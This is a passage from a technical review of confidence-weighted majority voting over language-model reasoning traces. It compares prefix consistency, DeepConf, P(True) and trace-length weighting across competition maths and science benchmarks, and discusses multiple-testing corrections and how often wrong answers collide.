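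Weighting by the reversed scores did little damage, because the weights are so similar. With a million tokens per question, weighting by the tail score cost between 0.2 and 1.3 points. Keeping only the top 10% of traces by the same score was disastrous. These accuracies, in percent, are for five million tokens per question:

| Test set | Single trace | Majority vote | Tail score, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
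| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 9.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| HMMT 2026 | 27.0 | 45.8 | 34.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 34.5 | 56.9 | 30.4 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 42.1 | 69.9 | 35.3 |

On AIME and BRUMO, the filtered vote was less accurate than a single random trace (pass@1). The small pool makes this a harsh test of the filter, because the top tenth of 64 traces is only six or seven traces, and resampling doesn't add new ones. But a small pool alone wouldn't push the vote below pass@1, so the filter must also be selecting wrong traces.

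A reversed score still carries information. Ranking Ministral3-14B's science traces with the lowest self-certainty first would give an AUROC of 0.682, higher than any score in the table above achieves for any model on that set. But knowing to reverse the ranking would require graded traces from this model, since the same score is not reversed for GPT-OSS-120B.

### A second test with too few traces

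Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, also ran DeepConf and self-certainty as baselines for their own method. Their results are weak evidence about competition questions, because they used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small non-reasoning model, on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, with at most eight traces per question.

With eight traces, a filter that keeps 25% leaves two votes, and a filter that keeps 10% leaves at most one. Unsurprisingly, all of these filters did worse than plain voting. On GSM8K they scored between 19.7% and 26.6%, compared with 31.6% for plain voting. The best of six weighted votes reached 33.4%, but Li and colleagues chose it by its score on the test questions. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 had a much larger effect, raising the plain vote to 41.3%.

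### Prefix consistency

Iwase and colleagues call their alternative score prefix consistency. After a model finishes a trace, a program keeps the first 75% of the tokens and has the model regenerate the rest. If the new ending gives the same answer, that answer gets a vote of weight 1. If the answers differ, each gets a vote of weight 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 in the linear, quadratic and cubic versions of the method, respectively.

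In the round-table problem, the correct number of seatings is 12. A trace whose original and regenerated answers are both 12 adds a full vote for 12. Under cubic weights, a trace whose answers are 72 and then 24 adds an eighth of a vote to each. Voting with linear weights is the same as a plain majority vote over all the original and regenerated answers.

Other researchers have used the openings of traces mainly to save tokens. *The Path of Least Resistance* (2026) groups traces with similar openings and finishes only the largest group. This fails when the correct answer isn't in that group. Prefix consistency keeps every trace, including those with unpopular answers.

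The method relies on correct traces repeating their answers more often than wrong ones. That was true in all 20 combinations. The table gives the percentage of correct traces that repeated their answer, followed by the percentage of wrong ones:

| Test set | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Nemotron3-30B | Nemotron2-9B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0 / 22.3 | 55.4 / 14.0 | 50.9 / 24.7 | 45.0 / 37.5 | 56.4 / 26.0 |
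| HMMT 2026 | 87.8 / 48.1 | 78.3 / 29.7 | 80.0 / 40.4 | 79.3 / 49.6 | 74.5 / 32.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 95.5 / 61.7 | 87.8 / 42.6 | 74.7 / 38.2 | 69.5 / 43.2 | 77.3 / 26.1 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 83.8 / 56.7 | 82.8 / 39.0 | 75.6 / 15.3 | 81.2 / 54.7 | 76.2 / 24.4 |

With one regeneration per trace, the within-question AUROC follows directly from these rates. If $r_C$ and $r_W$ are the repetition rates of correct and wrong traces, it equals

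$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + r_C - r_W}{2}$$

because a pair of traces that both repeat, or both change, counts as a tie. The average over all 20 combinations is 0.688, compared with 0.566 for both the tail score and P(True). Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20. The tail score beat it for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT and AIME, and P(True) beat it for Nemotron2-9B on every set except HMMT. It also worked well for Ministral3-14B, with an AUROC between 0.652 and 0.759.

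It is still unclear why correct traces repeat more often. Wrong answers repeated more often in mathematics than in science. Iwase and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that mathematical errors may be consistent miscalculations while scientific errors come from vaguer gaps in knowledge.

### The threshold with two possible answers

The paper's main theorem covers a question with one correct and one wrong answer. Suppose a share p of the traces are correct. A trace that changes its answer has given each of the two answers once, so it adds the same weight to both and makes no difference. Only the traces that repeat their answer matter. Over many traces, the correct answer therefore wins if

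$$p\,r_C > (1-p)\,r_W, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}$$

This is the weight-ratio threshold from jury-style voting with $R = r_C/r_W$. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science set, correct traces repeat their answer 66.0% of the time and wrong traces 22.3%, so R is about 3 and the threshold is 0.223/0.883, or about 25%. If 30 of 100 traces are correct, about 20 of them repeat their answer, compared with about 16 of the 70 wrong ones, so the correct answer wins a vote that it would lose 30 to 70 under majority voting.

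A 25% threshold is too optimistic for real questions, partly because of the two-answer assumption. With only two answers, every wrong answer that changes becomes the correct one. In the example, 74% of the regenerated answers would be correct, up from 30% of the originals. In the experiments, however, regenerated answers were about as accurate as the originals, so wrong answers must mostly have changed into other wrong answers.

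This is also why the choice of weights matters in practice, although not in the theorem. Suppose 30 of 100 traces are correct, 45 share a wrong answer and 25 are scattered, with the same repetition rates as before. If we ignore votes that an answer gains from other traces, the shared wrong answer wins 27.5 to 24.9 under linear weights, but the correct answer wins 21.1 to 14.4 under cubic weights. A popular wrong answer probably repeats more often than a stray one, however, which would narrow the correct answer's lead under cubic weights.

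Correct traces also repeat less often as questions get harder, while the rate for wrong traces changes much less. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B's correct traces repeat 66% of the time on a science question where half of its traces are right. The paper's fitted curve then implies a rate of about 40% on a question where only a quarter are right. If wrong traces still repeat 22.3% of the time, the correct answer on this curve needs about 32% of the traces to win, instead of the 25% it would need if correct traces always repeated 66% of the time.

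Iwase and colleagues also counted how often the correct answer had the most repeated traces, among questions with both correct and wrong traces. For GPT-OSS-120B, it did on 64% of science questions and all AIME questions. For Nemotron2-9B and Ministral3-14B, it did on only about 36% of science questions, so wrong answers often have the most repeated traces too.

### Accuracy with the same number of tokens

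The extra endings use tokens that could have paid for more traces. A new ending should add about 25% to the cost of a trace, and for four models the increase was between 25% and 34%. For Ministral3-14B it was 49% to 60%, because its new endings were longer than the parts they replaced. The next table takes this cost into account. It gives voted accuracy in percent with a million tokens per question, using quadratic weights for prefix consistency:

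| Model | Test set | Majority vote | Self-certainty | DeepConf tail | P(True) | Prefix consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | FrontierScience-Olympiad | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2026 | 74.5 | 74.9 | 75.8 | 74.3 | 76.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 92.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | BRUMO 2025 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 83.7 |
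| Nemotron3-30B | FrontierScience-Olympiad | 46.8 | 46.8 | 47.0 | 46.5 | 48.6 |
| Nemotron3-30B | HMMT 2026 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 78.7 |
| Nemotron3-30B | AIME 2025 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| Nemotron3-30B | BRUMO 2025 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.9 |
| Ministral3-14B | FrontierScience-Olympiad | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Ministral3-14B | HMMT 2026 | 44.0 | 42.9 | 42.7 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
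| Ministral3-14B | AIME 2025 | 53.5 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | 59.5 |
| Ministral3-14B | BRUMO 2025 | 69.1 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 65.8 | 71.9 |

On average over these 12 rows, prefix consistency gains 2.0 points, the tail score gains 0.2, self-certainty gains 0.1, and P(True) loses 0.5. Most individual gains amount to less than one problem on a 30-problem test. The largest, six points for Ministral3-14B on AIME, is about two problems.

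The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older scores. Iwase and colleagues tried three weightings for their own method but used the older scores directly as weights, to avoid overfitting a temperature to the test sets. Taubenfeld and colleagues got much of their gain from P(True) by tuning such a temperature. The weighting matters for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, where the tail score ranks traces better than prefix consistency but gains less in the vote. Under quadratic weights, a trace that repeats its answer counts four times as much as one that doesn't, while tail scores are all fairly similar and so give traces similar weights.

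Using the tail score more aggressively didn't solve this. Keeping only the top 10% of traces on the same HMMT problems gave 73.9% accuracy, slightly below the majority vote. No choice of temperature would have fixed the token scores for Ministral3-14B, because they ranked the traces in the wrong order.

Asking the model to rate each answer 0 or 1 gives one of the crudest confidence scores, but it sometimes did best. With a budget of five million tokens, it raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT from 76.3% to 80.7%, compared with 78.2% for prefix consistency with quadratic weights. This binary rating had helped least in the earlier experiments by Taubenfeld and colleagues. However, a reasoning model may write much more reasoning before it gives the rating, and the budget leaves out most of those tokens. The rating is also unreliable, and it lowered Ministral3-14B's accuracy on BRUMO from 69.9%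 to 62.7%.

### What a 21-fold token saving means

The paper's main result is that prefix consistency with cubic weights needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than majority voting to reach nearly the same accuracy, and up to 21 times fewer. "Nearly the same" means 99% of the improvement from a single trace to majority voting's best accuracy on the pool.

A plain vote takes many more tokens to cover that last stretch. On the science set, voting raises GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 33.8% to 50.0%. The plain vote gets 90% of this improvement with 107,000 tokens per question but needs 2.5 million to get 99%. The extra 2.4 million tokens add about one and a half points of accuracy.

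Prefix consistency reaches the 99% mark there with about a twentieth of the tokens the plain vote needs, one of its largest savings. At the 90% mark, it needs about half as many tokens as the plain vote, so someone content with 48% instead of 50% would save much less. Ministral3-14B on AIME is a stronger case because the saving is again about 20-fold and, with five million tokens, the quadratic version also reaches 61.6%, compared with 56.9% for majority voting.

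For Nemotron2-9B on HMMT, the 10% tail filter reached the 99% mark with only 8% of the plain vote's tokens. It never reached that mark for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, so the filter is hard to rely on without knowing in advance which model it will work for.

### Where regeneration gained little

On AIME, Nemotron3-30B needed 44% more tokens to reach the 99% mark with quadratic prefix-consistency weights than with the plain vote. On HMMT, it needed 10% more with quadratic weights, and cubic weights were only marginally better than plain voting. Iwase and colleagues attribute both results to a lack of room for improvement. Single traces were right 90.2% of the time on AIME, and majority voting reached 96.7%. On HMMT, the figures were 70.8% and 81.0%.

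Limited room for improvement is only part of the explanation. GPT-OSS-120B had a similar gap on AIME, from 78.9% to 90.0%, yet prefix consistency roughly halved the tokens it needed. Another explanation is that many of Nemotron3-30B's correct traces lost weight because their regenerated endings were wrong. Its original AIME answers were right 90% of the time, but its regenerated ones only 77%, the largest drop in the experiment.

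Adaptive-Consistency, which stops sampling once one answer has a safe lead, needed less than a quarter of the plain vote's tokens in both of these cases. It was less effective for GPT-OSS-120B on the science set, where it used 29% of the tokens, compared with about 5% for prefix consistency. The two methods could be combined, since Adaptive-Consistency sets when sampling stops and prefix consistency changes how the votes are counted, but Iwase and colleagues leave that to future work.

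Weighting failed in a different way for Nemotron2-9B on the science set. Correct traces repeated their answers 45.0% of the time and wrong ones 37.5%, so repetition was only a weak sign of correctness. With a million tokens, cubic weights gave 19.9% accuracy and the plain vote 20.3%.

### Choosing where to cut, and checking the grades

Cutting a trace earlier gives the model more chance to change a wrong answer, but it also makes correct answers less stable. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME, moving the cut from 75% to 25% of the trace lowered the repetition rate from 87.8% to 73.0% for correct traces and from 42.6% to 17.1% for wrong ones. The gap widened from 45 to 56 points, but each new ending took three times as much compute.

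Whether this improves on the plain vote depends on the token budget. With a cut at 25% and three new endings per trace, accuracy on HMMT with 250,000 tokens was 70.9%, below the plain vote's 73.6%. On the science set with five million tokens, the same token-heavy setting reached 56.2%, against 54.5% for the standard setting and 53.7% for the plain vote. The full comparison of settings covers only this model, so the best cut for the others is uncertain.

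Grading may be another weak point, because each model judged for itself whether two differently written answers were equivalent, except on AIME, where the integers only have to match. Iwase and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the traces of four models on the other three test sets, giving 12 combinations of model and test set. It disagreed with the original grades on fewer than 4% of traces in each mathematics combination, but on 9% to 17% in each science combination. Prefix consistency still ranked traces better than the best rival score in the same nine combinations. Its AUROC for GPT-OSS-120B on science rose from 0.719 to 0.778.

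## 280 comparisons of weighted voting with majority voting

Most gains from confidence weighting have been about a point or less, which is hard to distinguish from chance on any one model and test set. In September 2026, Althoubi compared weighted and plain votes in 280 combinations of model, test set and weighting method. After correction for the number of tests, no weighted vote was significantly better than the plain vote. But the tests could have detected only fairly large gains, so the individual votes that changed are more informative than the significance tests.

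### Eight models and seven weighted votes

The eight open-weight models include Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B twice each, once with reasoning on and once with it off. A flag in the prompt format controls this, so both versions have identical parameters. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B still writes out some working, but its MATH-500 answers average 1,200 tokens instead of 5,251. The other four are the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo-3-Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-3. Olmo-3-Think is a reasoning model, while Althoubi says Gemma-3 had no reasoning training.

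Each model answered 1,171 questions eight times, for a total of 74,944 traces across all models. The questions come from MATH-500, AIME (90 problems), the AMC (83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, whose top scorers qualify for AIME), GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro (300 questions with ten options each).

Six of the methods weight each vote by a single trace score:

- a probe's reading of the hidden state at the last token
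- the entropy of the answer tokens, with lower entropy counting as more confident
- the log-probability of the answer tokens
- the trace's length, with shorter traces scoring higher
- agreement, the share of the eight traces that give the same answer
- the number of hedging expressions such as "maybe" and "wait", with fewer scoring higher

The seventh method combines all six scores in a linear formula fitted on MATH-500, so the other four test sets show how well the formula works on new kinds of questions.

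Weighting votes by agreement can't change the result, because the most common answer also has the highest agreement and the weighting only increases its lead. This method accounts for 40 of the 280 combinations.

### Correcting for 280 tests

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if weighting had no effect. If weighting had no effect in any of the 280 comparisons, about one in 20, or 14, would still be significant at the 0.05 level by chance, and at least one such result would be almost certain.

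Althoubi used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/280, or about 0.00018. If it passes, the procedure compares the next with 0.05/279, and so on until one fails. The smallest p-value in the study was 0.0161, about 90 times the first threshold, so the procedure stopped at the first step and none of the 280 comparisons was significant.

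Such a strict threshold could easily hide a real gain, so the uncorrected count matters more here. Only five of the 280 combinations had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The correction therefore didn't remove many promising results.

But finding fewer than 14 significant results isn't additional evidence that weighting is useless. The figure of 14 comes from assuming that p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and here they weren't, because the weighted and majority votes rarely differed. They differed on 1,010 decisions, or 3.6 per combination. Even if a weighted vote gains five questions and loses none, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625. Many combinations had too few differing decisions to reach significance whatever their direction, and the median p-value was 1. Althoubi makes the same point and treats the decisions themselves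 as the main evidence.

The following table gives the smallest gain a sign test could detect on each test set, assuming the weighted vote makes no new mistakes. The weighted vote must answer six more questions correctly than the majority vote to pass the uncorrected 5% level, and 14 more to pass the first step of the correction.

| Test set | Questions | Smallest gain at the 5% level | Smallest gain after correction |
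|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 300 | 2.0 points | 4.7 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 3.0 points | 7.1 points |
| AIME | 90 | 6.7 points | 15.6 points |
| AMC | 83 | 7.2 points | 16.9 points |

On MATH-500, the four reasoning models' majority votes were right 96.4% to 97.0% of the time, leaving each with 15 to 18 wrong answers. For a gain to be detectable, a weighted vote would have had to correct at least 14 of them without making any new mistakes. Taubenfeld and colleagues found an average gain of about 1% by pooling nine models' results. A gain of that size would have been undetectable in nearly all of these 280 tests.

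### The votes that changed

The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 64,566 of 65,576 cases, or 98.5%. In the remaining 1,010, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If exactly one of the two votes was right in each of these cases, weighting changed about 569 answers from wrong to right and about 441 from right to wrong, for a net gain of about 128, or 0.2 percentage points over all cases.

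This small gain may be real. If the 1,010 decisions were independent coin tosses, 56.3% would be about four standard errors above one half. But the methods reweight the same eight traces and the models answer the same questions, so the decisions aren't independent and the true uncertainty is larger. The share also fell from 58.9% to 56.6% and then 56.3% as Althoubi added models. The evidence suggests that weighting is slightly better than a coin toss when it changes the answer but changes too few answers to matter much.

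This result applies only to weighting. Fu and colleagues also found that weighting alone had almost no effect, but their 10% filter produced large gains and losses. Eight traces are too few to test a filter that strict. Using eight traces isn't obviously an unfair test of weighting, though, because smaller votes produce more ties for confidence scores to break.

### When a higher answer probability goes with errors

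The fitted formula gives each score a coefficient. A positive coefficient means that, with the other five scores held equal, a higher value goes with correct answers. A negative one means that it goes with wrong answers. Althoubi put all the scores on the same scale, so the sizes are comparable within a model:

| Model | Reasoning | Answer-token log-probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | on | −0.176 | 1.018 |
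| Qwen3-8B | off | +0.129 | 1.943 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | −0.379 | 1.149 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | −0.080 | 1.970 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | on | −0.101 | 1.068 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | on | −0.249 | 0.830 |
| Gemma-3-12B | none | +0.298 | 1.573 |
| Gemma-3-27B | none | +0.211 | 1.311 |

In Qwen3-8B, the answer-token coefficient changes sign when reasoning is switched on, although the parameters stay the same. In Qwen3-32B, the coefficient is negative in both modes but much closer to zero with reasoning off.

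Althoubi suggests that a reasoning model has settled on its answer before it writes the answer token. If so, the token's probability reflects how firmly the reasoning led to that answer, whether or not it is right. This fits Bahuguna's finding that traces put overwhelming probability on their answer even when it is unpopular.

The sign change is weak evidence. Each coefficient comes from a single fit and has no error bar. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B gave two or more wrong answers on only 25 of the 500 MATH-500 questions, so a few questions could have determined the sign. A negative coefficient also doesn't mean the score would point the wrong way by itself, because the formula already accounts for agreement and the other scores. The fact that the coefficient is negative in all four reasoning configurations is more convincing.

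Answer-token entropy, evaluated by itself, is also unreliable. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, its AUROC is 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME. If you chose the score's direction using one dataset, it would be backwards on the other.

Agreement has by far the largest coefficient in every model, so the formula mostly duplicates the information in the vote count. Its AUROC averaged 0.0003 lower than that of agreement alone on the four test sets it wasn't fitted on.

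### How lucky guesses limit a score

On a multiple-choice question, a model can pick the right option without knowing the answer. A trace score can't distinguish such a lucky guess from an unlucky one, and this limits its AUROC. Althoubi derives the limit by assuming that a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and picks an option at random on the rest. If c is the chance of guessing right and a is the model's accuracy, then

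$$a = K+(1-K)c, \qquad K=\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Some of the correct answers come from knowledge, and an ideal score ranks all of these above every wrong answer. The others are lucky guesses, which outrank a wrong answer only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

$$\text{ceiling}=\frac{K}{a}+\frac12\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

For example, Gemma-3-12B is right on 38.6% of its usable answers to GPQA-Diamond, where a random guess is right 25% of the time. This gives K = 0.181. A thousand such answers would include 181 known answers and 819 guesses, and about 205 of the guesses would be right. So 53% of the model's correct answers are lucky guesses, and the ceiling is 0.470 + 0.265 = 0.735. Agreement reaches an AUROC of 0.605 for this model, which looks less poor against this ceiling than against a maximum of 1.

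Stronger models and questions with more options have higher ceilings. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B has a ceiling of 0.927 on GPQA-Diamond, and agreement reaches 0.773. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the ceilings range from 0.980 to 0.992. Agreement is below the ceiling in all 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice set.

The formula doesn't give a strict ceiling for real models. Althoubi argues that partial knowledge would lower the ceiling further, but misconceptions can raise it. If a tempting wrong option makes the model do worse than chance on questions it doesn't know, fewer of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

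These AUROCs compare answers to different questions, whereas voting compares traces for the same question. Under the same assumptions, the traces for a question are either all correct or random guesses. If they are all correct, weighting can't improve the vote. If they are guesses, no score can distinguish the correct traces from the wrong ones, so within-question AUROC could not exceed 0.5. Real models often fall between these cases, with some options more likely than others, which leaves some room for a useful score. But the argument helps explain why gains on multiple-choice science are so hard to get.

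### Trace length and reasoning training

The length of a trace is the easiest of these scores to compute, because counting tokens requires no access to probabilities or hidden states. Wrong traces tend to be longer. *U-Space* (2026) pooled three models on four benchmarks and found that the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, although the two groups overlapped substantially.

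In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) argue that trace length becomes a useful score only after reasoning training. They compared Qwen2.5 models with reasoning models built from them on ten mostly knowledge-based test sets. After reasoning training, length predicted correctness about as well as the model's stated confidence did. The sum of the two scores beat either one alone in 110 of 120 comparisons for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models.

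Devic and colleagues also investigated why trace length helps predict whether an answer is correct. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, can encourage long wrong answers because it divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its length. But training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO raised the average AUROC of length from 0.558 to 0.585, and a variant without this division raised it to 0.591, so the length bias in GRPO can't be the whole explanation. They suggest instead that length is informative because long traces contain more words such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model could easily have continued in a different direction.

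Althoubi had also predicted that reasoning would strengthen the link between length and correctness, and found no such difference on MATH-500:

| Model | Reasoning | AUROC of length on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | none | 0.929 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | on | 0.897 |
| Gemma-3-12B | none | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 0.865 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | on | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 0.854 |
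| Qwen3-8B | off | 0.838 |

Only the two Gemma models are a direct test of whether reasoning training is necessary, because Qwen3 has had that training even when its reasoning is off. The Gemma models rank first and third. If Althoubi's description of their training is right, this is strong evidence against Devic and colleagues' general claim.

Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice sets. In competition mathematics, harder problems need much more working, so length varies widely and increases with difficulty. Format alone can't explain the disagreement, because Devic and colleagues also used trivia questions with free-form answers. The amount of working a question needs seems a more likely explanation. Devic and colleagues did test length on open-ended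 mathematics, but only with a reasoning model, so that test can't settle the question.

The words they point to may add little information beyond length. In Althoubi's data, counting hedging expressions gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.474 after removing the effect of length.

The link between trace length and accuracy also differs between reasoning models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided each model's MATH-500 traces into ten groups by length. For DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller derivatives, accuracy was much lower among the longest traces. But for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the longest group was 84.4% accurate, a few points below its best group.

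### Length within a question, and DeepConf's score

An AUROC of 0.9 across questions could come entirely from hard questions having long traces, which wouldn't help a vote among traces for the same question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) controlled for question difficulty and found that shorter traces for the same question were more accurate, consistently across ten reasoning models.

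Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, compared trace length with DeepConf's lowest-window score, using 16 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for each of 200 MATH-500 and 300 GSM8K problems. On MATH-500, the within-question AUROC was 0.715 for length and 0.585 for DeepConf's score. On GSM8K, the two were nearly equal, at 0.636 and 0.625. Removing the part of DeepConf's score that length explains lowered its AUROC to about chance (0.486 on MATH-500 and 0.520 on GSM8K).

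The lowest-window score depends on length because it is a minimum, and a longer trace has more windows that could be low. Mallappa followed individual MATH-500 traces and found that the score fell by 0.74 on average as a trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. Shuffling the same token confidences reduced the drop to 0.15. Token confidence drifts slowly, so low values cluster, and averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't smooth them out.

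These results come from one small model and fairly easy problems. Only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both correct and wrong answers, and many traces were shorter than a single window, which makes their lowest-window score just their average confidence. The vote was right on 92.0% of the MATH-500 problems, and at least one of the 16 traces was right on 92.5%, so better voting could have gained at most one more problem. Mallappa's results therefore don't show that DeepConf's gains on HMMT come from length, but they make it essential to compare any new trace score with length.

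### Voting with length

Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, weight each trace by

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1\ell)}}$$

where ℓ is the trace's length in standard deviations above or below the average for the first question. The method starts with $w_0=0$ and $w_1=-1$. A trace one standard deviation shorter than average then has a weight of 0.73 and one that is one standard deviation longer has 0.27, a ratio of 2.7. Most token confidence scores differ far less than this.

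Before weighting the votes on each question, the method adjusts the two numbers without an answer key. It labels traces that agree with the majority vote as correct and all others as wrong, then refits the curve to those labels.

The following accuracies, in percent, are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, a total of 90 problems. Each cell gives the plain vote, a vote among only the three shortest traces, and the length-weighted vote, in that order:

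| Traces | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.9 / 55.9 / 58.6 | 68.8 / 68.8 / 70.9 |
| 5 | 59.7 / 58.5 / 61.1 | 70.9 / 71.4 / 72.7 |
| 8 | 62.1 / 59.6 / 62.9 | 72.0 / 72.7 / 73.8 |
| 10 | 63.2 / 60.0 / 63.9 | 72.4 / 73.2 / 74.2 |

Length weighting helped at every vote size. Much of the gain with three traces probably comes from breaking ties, since three different answers leave a plain vote without a winner. For the DeepSeek model, the gain shrank from 2.7 points with three traces to 0.7 with ten, while for QwQ-32B it stayed close to two points. Parascandolo and colleagues report much larger gains for small models without reasoning training, up to 11.7 points over majority voting on MATH. But they took those majority-vote results from an earlier paper, so different traces or grading could explain part of the gain.

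Filtering by length is riskier than weighting. Keeping only the three shortest of ten traces lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 3.2 points and raised QwQ-32B's by 0.8. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that the single shortest trace is usually more accurate than a random one, but that majority voting generally does best. In *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), discarding traces longer than 12,000 words improved results on both years of AIME problems tested, but much tighter limits made them much worse.

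Althoubi's study also included length-weighted votes. Its null result doesn't contradict these gains, because a two-point improvement on 90 AIME problems is fewer than two problems, and the sign test needed a difference of at least six problems to reach the uncorrected 5% level.

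## Wrong answers that most traces share

No weighting or filter can correct a vote in which every trace gives the same wrong answer, and a few correct traces don't help much. If 90 of 100 traces share a wrong answer and the other 10 are right, a correct trace must count more than nine times as much as a wrong one for the right answer to win. When filtering worked unusually well, for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025, correct traces were only about 2.2 times as likely as wrong ones to survive. If only five traces are right and the other 95 share a wrong answer, a filter that keeps the top 10% will keep five wrong traces even if it ranks all the correct ones first, and an unweighted vote will tie.

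### The collision index

How often voting runs into this problem depends on whether a model's wrong answers scatter or pile up in one place. Althoubi measures this with the collision index, the chance that two wrong traces drawn at random from the same question give the same wrong answer:

$$C=\sum_{a}\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here n is the number of wrong traces for the question, and $n_a$ is the number that give the wrong answer a. The index requires at least two wrong traces, so a model's score on a test set is the average over all questions that have at least two.

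The round-table problem had two scenarios, each with four correct and six wrong traces. In the scenario where voting succeeds, two wrong traces answer 72 and the other four all differ. There are 6 × 5 = 30 ways to draw one wrong trace and then another, and the answers match in two of them, so the index is 2/30, or 0.07. In the scenario where voting fails, five wrong traces answer 72 and one answers 24, so the answers match in 20 of the 30 draws and the index is 0.67.

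The index depends on the answer format. Even with wrong votes spread evenly over the wrong options, it would be about 0.33 on a four-option question but could be close to zero on AIME.

### Qwen3 with reasoning on and off

Althoubi's 280 comparisons of weighted and plain votes included Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, so the same parameters produced both sets of answers. The table shows the collision index and the share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight traces were right:

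| Test set | Model | Collision, reasoning on | Collision, reasoning off | Under half right, reasoning on | Under half right, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
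| AMC | 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | 15.0% | 21.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | 11.4% | 18.6% |

Collision was higher with reasoning on in all ten combinations, by a median of 0.13. The ten results come from two closely related models and aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten coin tosses all landing heads, which happens about once in a thousand tries. Several of the differences are also uncertain enough that they could be zero.

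Another weakness of the comparison is that the two modes fail on different questions. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave at least two wrong answers on 25 questions with reasoning on and on 117 with it off. The 25 may be questions where one wrong answer is especially likely. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions with at least two wrong answers in both modes. Collision was still higher with reasoning on, by a median of 0.12, in all nine combinations that had enough such questions.

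Reasoning also reduced the number of different answers, from 522 to 339 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. This is weaker evidence, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will usually produce fewer different answers. The multiple-choice sets avoid that problem because the options are the same in both modes. On those sets, wrong traces still agreed more often with reasoning on.

The experiment doesn't show why this happens. One plausible explanation is that reasoning lets a model catch careless slips, which lead to different wrong answers in different traces, but not misconceptions, which lead many traces to the same wrong answer.

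### Why overall accuracy barely shows the effect

When correct traces are in the minority, the correct answer is less likely to win the vote if the wrong traces mostly give the same answer. Among questions where one to three of the eight traces were right, voting picked the correct answer 6.7% of the time for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. These rates come from few questions, and the corresponding difference across all eight models in the study wasn't significant (p = 0.10).

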